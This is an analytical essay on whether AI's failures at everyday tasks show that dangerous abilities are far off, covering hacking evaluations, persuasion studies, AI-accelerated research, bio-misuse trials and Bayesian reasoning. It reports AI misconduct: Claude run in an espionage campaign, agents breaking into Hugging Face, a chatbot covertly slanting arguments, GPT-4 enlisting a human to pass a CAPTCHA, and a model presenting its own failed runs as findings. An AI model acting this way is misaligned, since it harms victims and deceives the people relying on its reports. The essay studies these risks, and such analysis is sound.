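The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

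Anthropic's report *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes a group that used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Claude's output was sometimes false, and included passwords that didn't work.

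Companies' safety documents changed soon afterwards. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports the model's test results, OpenAI for the first time treated a model as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI had no firm proof that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

The clearest jump came in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier. When the company asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred tries. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

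In AISI's separate tests, Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack.

Nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model would get into a well-protected one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, and METR later investigated the incident.

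In the spring of 2026, when AI could do most of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the best model in published tests still misread about half of the clocks. GPT-5.5, which had completed the network attack, scored below 1% on the simple ARC-AGI-3 games, though this was probably partly because it had poor memory between moves. The games are the better comparison because both results come from the same model.

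### Persuasion

AI could out-argue ordinary people before it could hack like an expert. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. They first released this result in March 2024, when leading chatbots still miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

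*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford, compared AI with debate champions and professional fundraising canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. These results are much stronger evidence of professional-level skill than beating volunteers recruited online.

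The second result is harder to dismiss because people gave real money, rather than just telling a researcher that an argument had changed their minds.

Another experiment suggests that AI persuasion depends heavily on the method used. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

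The effect may have been small because someone who rarely mentions economic policy would rarely hear the chatbot's arguments, or because people change their minds mainly when they are paying attention to an argument. Either way, an assistant that quietly slants its answers looks less worrying than many people feared, at least over two months and on one issue. A chatbot that openly asks for something looks more worrying, though people can refuse to talk to it. A campaign of mass persuasion would first have to get millions of people to listen, which neither experiment tested.

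### AI research

It is harder to say when AI became good at AI research, because no exam covers a researcher's whole job. METR instead looked at whether Anthropic, which relies heavily on AI, was improving its models faster than before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

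The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

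METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the 1.9 figure, AI's help accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index covers well-specified tasks, so the pace of improvement at messier work could be quite different.

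A doubling also does not mean that AI can replace the researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its successor alone.

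Doubling the pace of progress may still require an enormous amount of help. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from two sources, more computing power for training and better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four while computing power still adds one means that algorithms must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
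2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which use computing power too. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing power for experiments, the researchers' work must then speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. That brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

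The second step affects the answer most. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds rather than half, a threefold improvement in algorithms would need about 5 times the work instead of 9 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

That agreement is weak support. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

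### Anthropic's own threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration likely.

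The company's account changed quickly that autumn. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In a filing to investors on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a big acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it admitted that this had already happened. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that the model had not met the threshold by itself. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

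METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

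This is awkward for anyone who expects a clear warning. The company had all of its own data and had written the definition itself, but it was still unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. Measurement may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

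Close observers were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

### The dates side by side

| Ability | Standard | When AI first met it | What AI still couldn't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
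| Persuasion | More persuasive than ordinary people | By March 2024 | Reliably count the letters in a word |
| Persuasion | More persuasive than debate champions and canvassers | By June 2026 | Reliably load a dishwasher |
| Hacking | Some expert-level tasks | 2025 | Read more than about one clock in seven |
| Hacking | Most expert-level tasks, and a whole simulated attack | April 2026 | Read more than about half of clocks; work out simple games |
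| AI research | Help one company to progress about twice as fast | By October 2026 | Tidy toys in an unfamiliar home more than 40% of the time |
| AI research | Replace a company's researchers | Not yet | |

These are the dates of the measurements, so the abilities could be somewhat older. The last column also lists only selected failures. By 2026 AI could do plenty of everyday things, such as recognising birds and following a conversation, and a table of those would give the opposite impression.

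### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni's 2020 list of warning signs is a fairer test, because he chose the signs in advance and said what they were for. He proposed four "canaries" that would give early warning of human-level AI, as the birds once warned miners of bad air. The blog post *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his article in full, interspersed with a critic's objections.

| Canary | What Etzioni wanted to see | State in December 2026 | Before the dangerous abilities? |
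| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Turing test | An assistant like Alexa having a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Appeared by late 2022 | Yes, by two years or more in the case of expert-level hacking |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving | Partly: very safe in prepared areas, but can't drive everywhere | Partly |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues, across a wide range of cases | Partly: strong in simulated consultations | Partly |
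| Setting its own learning problems | Deciding what to learn, gathering data and using feedback | Partly | No, it arrived alongside them |

Etzioni's conversation canary gave advance warning. He had told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa didn't know. He wrote that when AI can't understand what "it" refers to, "it's hard to believe it is poised to take over the world". ChatGPT could discuss luggage and many other subjects from November 2022. That was more than two years before AISI saw a model complete an expert-level hacking task, and nearly three and a half years before Mythos Preview.

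Whether the driving canary gave warning depends on how strictly one reads "human-level". By September 2025, Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of roads. If that is enough, the canary gave about seven months' warning before Mythos Preview. If the cars must also be able to drive anywhere a person can, they have not reached human level yet, and the dangerous abilities came first.

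Medical diagnosis is a similar case. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in text conversations with either an AI or one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated the AI higher on most measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But the doctors weren't used to working by text, and the AI never had to examine anyone.

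The fourth canary was nearly the same as one of the dangers it was meant to warn of. An AI that chooses its own learning problems, collects the data and learns from the results is already doing AI research, so its arrival can't give much warning. Even the critic, who thought Etzioni far too relaxed, agreed in 2020 that this canary probably wouldn't happen within ten years.

Etzioni wrote that when a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He may turn out to be right. More than four years after the first one collapsed, Anthropic's models still don't count, under its own policy, as able to replace its researchers. But a model that can break into networks is dangerous well before it reaches human level.

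Etzioni also said the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, was right "until the canaries start dying". By that standard, worrying should have started around the end of 2022. Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) shows how easily the standard could shift, since Etzioni was already discussing a better Turing test that October. Looking for a better test was reasonable then, because GPT-3 often wrote nonsense, but a warning sign is of little use unless people agree beforehand how they will respond to it.

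The critic's main objection was that preparation takes years, so waiting for a canary was like refusing to fund the US Centers for Disease Control until a local epidemic was spreading. The comparison was a good one for early 2020. The objection doesn't depend on any forecast of when AI will gain particular abilities, so Etzioni's partial success doesn't refute it.

Choosing better warning signs might help. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed asking experts which advances many others depend on and mapping those dependencies, instead of picking tasks by intuition. This method at least requires someone to explain why a sign should appear before the danger.

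### Why messy work still matters

The best argument today for the reassurance that advanced AI is far off comes from office work, where models with very high test scores still make basic mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

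The mistakes were often failures of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it produced a cluttered chart, whereas a designer made a simple one.

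A November round tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to notice their mistakes.

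A sceptic can fairly say that the benchmarks behind most alarming claims measure tidy tasks, and that taking control of anything important would be messy. Difficulty with messy tasks may also prevent AI from making major research contributions alone. If so, an inability to recognise bad experiments is better evidence of how far AI still has to go than an inability to load a dishwasher.

One problem with relying on this weakness is that it may not last. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, AI failed all of his tasks, but by October Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. The best average score rose by 17 points in the next round, less than a month later, though differences between the rounds might explain some of that.

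The other problem is that the dangerous abilities don't have to be reliable to matter. Epoch can't publish a report that is 65% right, but a hacker who gets into three networks out of ten is dangerous. A persuader can fail with most people and still raise more money than a canvasser. In AI research, Anthropic's staff can throw away the bad experiments, which is presumably how a company can double its pace with models that none of its researchers would trust to work alone.

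### Which version of the argument survives?

The argument fails if it depends on everyday skills coming before advanced ones, because AI could do most of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before it could read a clock as well as a person.

A looser version would say that everyday skills usually come first, but whether that holds depends heavily on the task chosen. Machines could turn left across traffic in 2007, recognise birds by 2014 and resolve ambiguous pronouns in 2019, all years before they could hack like experts, but they still can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Waiting for the left turn would have given nearly 19 years' warning of expert-level hacking, while waiting for the coffee would have given none. How easy these tasks are for people doesn't show which one to watch.

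The shared-obstacle version of the argument is stronger, provided that the obstacle is the right one. For hacking, language is a good candidate. In 2016 DARPA held a contest in which programs found and repaired software flaws with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, had no grasp of language, and it came last when it later competed against human teams. The systems that eventually reached expert level were all language models, which had learned to hold a conversation first. Alexa's confusion over the trophy was therefore better evidence than it looked that expert hacking was far off, because it showed that Alexa lacked a grasp of language that such hacking seems to need.

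Cyber, research and persuasion abilities turned out not to need a model of the physical world, which LeCun considered the missing ingredient. He has allowed for part of this by making an exception for mathematics and software. The remaining obstacle is judgement in messy work, which may well hold back fully automated research but didn't stop the pace from doubling.

The physical version applies to what a person or an AI could do with these three abilities, not to the abilities themselves. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophes that affect around a tenth of humanity, and from which the world could recover, from those that permanently end humanity's prospects. One of their examples of the first kind, a cyberattack that cripples a country's financial system, requires no robots.

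An AI that meant to operate without people would have a harder time. The robots of 2026 can't repair power lines or run chip factories. Until they can, an AI that got rid of everyone would soon lose its electricity. This limits one of the worst outcomes, and the slow progress in housework is evidence for that limit.

But it restricts an AI much less if people are willing to do the physical work. GPT-4 got a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA in 2023, and in 2026 AI was better than professionals at getting money from people. Software also controls much of the physical world. In April, AISI had Mythos Preview attack a simulated industrial plant. It failed because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the machinery, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could have operated the controls.

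## Does hands-on laboratory skill still limit biological misuse?

Biology is the best case for the physical version of the argument, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. If hands-on laboratory skill is the main barrier, AI could exceed any virologist's knowledge without making an attack much more likely.

### Why instructions may not be enough

According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, instructions for most of the relevant techniques were published decades ago, and the hard part is carrying them out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to put such weapons within reach of amateurs. In the programmes she has studied, lack of skill and poor organisation were bigger obstacles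 than lack of information or equipment.

Her main example comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Even then, they needed another three years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment, conditions and expertise, and the final weapon differed from the original. The plant assigned to make a second Soviet weapon also couldn't produce it until the weapon's designers came to help.

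Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge includes laboratory tips, skills that individuals may not know they are using, and things a team knows that no single member does. Teams lose this shared knowledge when they split up. Secret programmes usually start with little expertise, and the need to avoid detection makes it harder for their members to learn from one another.

She disagrees with people who think AI changes this, because a user without training can't tell good advice from bad, and even perfect advice has to be adapted to the laboratory at hand. She adds that producing an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon and that later stages require other skills.

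The Soviet staff were professionals with a state behind them, which makes an amateur's prospects look poor. But they were trying to produce a weapon in a factory rather than a small amount in a laboratory, and they couldn't send an adviser a photograph of a failed experiment and get an answer in seconds. The case shows how much knowledge the written instructions left out, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge someone could have written down.

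### How much of the skill can people learn?

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together things that are easy and hard to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate how long each kind of skill takes to acquire:

| Skill | Time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
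| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these is a real barrier, but they think the simplest misuse requires only basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still in high school, enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, because most of these students had teachers and a well-stocked laboratory.

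Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that language models can put the elements of success into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, and they report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn dangerous technical work, but in chemistry rather than biology. The models' guidance was good on paper, but nobody followed it in a laboratory.

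The two sides disagree mostly about which skills an attack would require, and researchers can't responsibly settle that by attempting one. They can measure how good AI's practical advice is and how far novices get on harmless tasks when they use it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology experiments, and the designers deliberately included practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Many questions require interpreting a picture, including 172 of the 279 in the version that Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

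Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could search the internet, but they couldn't consult colleagues or AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. A virologist with a week and a helpful colleague would presumably do better, so the comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage.

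Scores soon rose further, with xAI reporting about 60% for its Grok 4 model in August 2025. A year later, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provided useful information about models. Recent gains had come mainly on difficult tasks, including some that researchers consider relevant to real risks.

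AI also helped novices with the VCT. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written biology tests over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. On the VCT they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly above the experts. However, the group was very small and had more time than the experts. Even with AI, the novices scored considerably lower than o3 had alone, although o3 was one of the models they could use.

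### What the experts had expected

In the months before the VCT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached various milestones, including such a result. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

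The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants didn't expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

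This is one of the most direct tests available of whether experts can judge how hard a dangerous ability is for AI. They thought AI was more than five years from a milestone that it reached within months. However, the milestone involved only a written test, not hands-on laboratory work.

The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people.

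But when the institute asked another panel a similar question in the second half of 2025, after o3's result, the median answer was again 0.3%, not five times as high. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second panel included different people and its question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result suggests that people may predict a milestone will alarm them and then not be alarmed when AI reaches it, a problem similar to the one with Etzioni's canaries.

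### Novices at the bench

The second panel's job was to predict the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

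Participants had five tasks that together represented the work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the only teaching was safety training and a four-hour course on using AI.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For most of the trial, the best available models were o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. By December 2026, all of these models were more than a year old.

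| Result | With AI | Internet only | AI rate divided by internet rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells alive, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

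Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result can't show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that combined all five tasks. The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished. The result suggests that AI helped modestly, though it may have had no effect. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the upper end of the interval makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least with those AI models and that amount of training.

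More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to keep cells alive without AI or a teacher, although this was supposed to be tacit knowledge that people pick up from a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues. But very few in either group completed all three core tasks, as Ouagrham-Gormley would have expected, even though they did not have to find equipment, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

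An earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants, some of whom used OpenAI's o1. Its results also slightly favoured those who used o1, but were too uncertain to show an effect.

### Wrong in the other direction

Before the Active Site results came out, the institute's panel predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with what happened:

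| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew the work best. The groups were small, so this could be chance, but it fits Minsky's remark that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Someone who has handled cells for 20 years may have forgotten that it was once difficult.

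So forecasters expected AI to master the written test much later than it did and to help people with laboratory work sooner than it did. In 2016, AI researchers similarly overestimated how long advanced mathematics would take AI and underestimated how long laundry would take.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

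### Why good advice didn't produce good results

Part of the explanation is that "expert level" on the VCT was a low standard. o3 outperformed 94% of virologists but still got more than half of the questions wrong. Novices often can't recognize bad advice that an experienced scientist may notice.

In VCT questions, an expert has also already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in technical language. In the laboratory, novices had to do all this themselves, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a movement is easier to copy after watching it than after reading about it.

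Poor laboratory skill was only part of the problem, however. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It concentrated on the DNA task, which starts with planning that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group got this planning right. Since only 12 completed the task, bench work appeared to have stopped most of them.

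But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the whole group therefore breaks down as follows:

- 29 of 77 people, or 38%, had a workable plan.
- 12 of those 29, or 41%, succeeded at the bench.
- Multiplying the two gives about 16%, the share of the whole group that completed the task.

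If AI had given everyone a workable plan without improving their laboratory skills, up to 41% might have succeeded. That is more than twice as many people as actually did, but about six in ten would still have failed. The 41% figure is probably too high, because people who got the planning right may also have been better at laboratory work, and 17 of the 77 never requested any materials.

The trial is less reassuring for 2026 than its headline result suggests. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The forecasters who predicted 7% for a 2026 repeat didn't have this analysis. But the analysis doesn't show what novices would do with the newer models, and no repeat of the trial with them seems to have come out yet.

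In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials every six months, because four new leading models came out during this one. The author also notes that the trial directly tested only one danger, that AI could help novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers know much less about how much AI helps people who already have the practical skills. Missing knowledge may be the main obstacle for them, and VCT results suggest that AI can supply a good deal of it.

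### Could machines do the bench work?

A laboratory robot has an easier job than a household robot. Its owners can standardise the containers and fix everything in place, so the robot can repeat the same movements and doesn't need the dexterity required to tidy an unfamiliar bedroom.

Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a plan and then operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replaced supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and related molecules, so the system never had to keep cells alive.

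AutoDNA therefore moves the hands-on skill from the person who wants the experiment to the people who run the laboratory, which could be enough to remove the barrier for a customer. NTI's *Risky Business* says that "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for remote customers, already remove the need for years of hands-on training, and suggests that AI-driven research without any human involvement may be possible within a decade.

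A novice who used such a laboratory would avoid the bench work that stopped many people in Active Site's trial, but would have to submit the experiment to a company that could refuse it. At present, the company's staff may notice a suspicious request. If AI takes over their work, that check disappears unless somebody replaces it, so NTI wants automated laboratories to have built-in safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought deliberate safeguards could work well. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, their median estimate of the annual epidemic risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

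## How much should a failure at an easy task change a forecast?

Forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak after Active Site's trial, which tested work an attack would require. A robot's trouble with a dishwasher is much less relevant to hacking or persuasion, so it should presumably change a forecast less. We can calculate how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

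Suppose someone thinks a feared ability has a 40% chance of arriving within three years, and then learns that AI fails at some easy task. The new forecast depends on how likely that failure was if the ability is near, and how likely it was if the ability isn't near. To keep the sums simple, assume that AI is certain to fail if the ability isn't near, and let f be the chance that it fails even though the ability is near. Then:

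new chance = 0.4f / (0.4f + 0.6)

If f is 90%, the chance falls only to 0.36/0.96, or 37.5%. If the task is nearly a prerequisite for the ability, so that f is 30%, the chance falls to 0.12/0.72, or about 17%.

| Link between the task and the feared ability | Chance of failure if the ability is near | The 40% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 40% |
| Weak | 90% | 37.5% |
| Moderate | 60% | 29% |
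| Near-prerequisite | 30% | 17% |

The numbers are only illustrations. Disputes are usually about which row applies, and two people can disagree about that even if they agree about what robots can't do and about the original 40%.

Even the forecast in the bottom row, 17%, is too high to call the ability "far off", since it is about the chance of rolling a six. A failure would lower the forecast from 40% to 5% only if it were about 8% likely when the ability was near. Few tasks are tied that closely to a dangerous ability, because even if a task is a prerequisite, AI could master it next year and the dangerous ability soon afterwards.

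Anyone who treats failure as strong evidence also has to treat success as strong evidence. Suppose AI would fail the task 30% of the time if the ability were near and 90% of the time if it weren't. If the forecast that the ability is near starts at 40%, a failure lowers it to 18% and a success raises it to 82%.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Five unrelated failures, each 90% likely if the ability is near, would together lower a 40% forecast to 28%. But robots fail with dishwashers, laundry, beds, toys and coffee for much the same reasons, so these failures together count for little more than one. And someone who already knew that robots can't do housework when they settled on 40% shouldn't lower their forecast when they hear it again.

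### When a failure is informative

A failure at an easy task is informative if progress toward the feared ability would also tend to make AI succeed at the task. This is clearest when the task is part of the ability. Laboratory work is part of making a pathogen, and expert hacking seems to require a good grasp of language, so failures at laboratory work or language are worth taking seriously. Loading a dishwasher isn't part of hacking, so failing at it is less informative about that ability. Even when a task is part of the ability, failure can mislead if AI can get around the task, as GPT-4 did when it got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

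Performance on a task can also be evidence about an ability that doesn't include the task, if AI would learn both from the same kind of data or feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

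METR therefore gave models some tasks that require judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An AI researcher doesn't need to grade philosophy, but both grading philosophy and AI research are hard to check quickly and reliably, so weakness at one is some evidence of weakness at the other. In another task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. That failure is stronger evidence, because designing tests is part of AI research. A robot's failure at housework is weaker evidence about whether a model can hack, because robots learn housework largely from recorded movements, which a model doesn't need to learn hacking.

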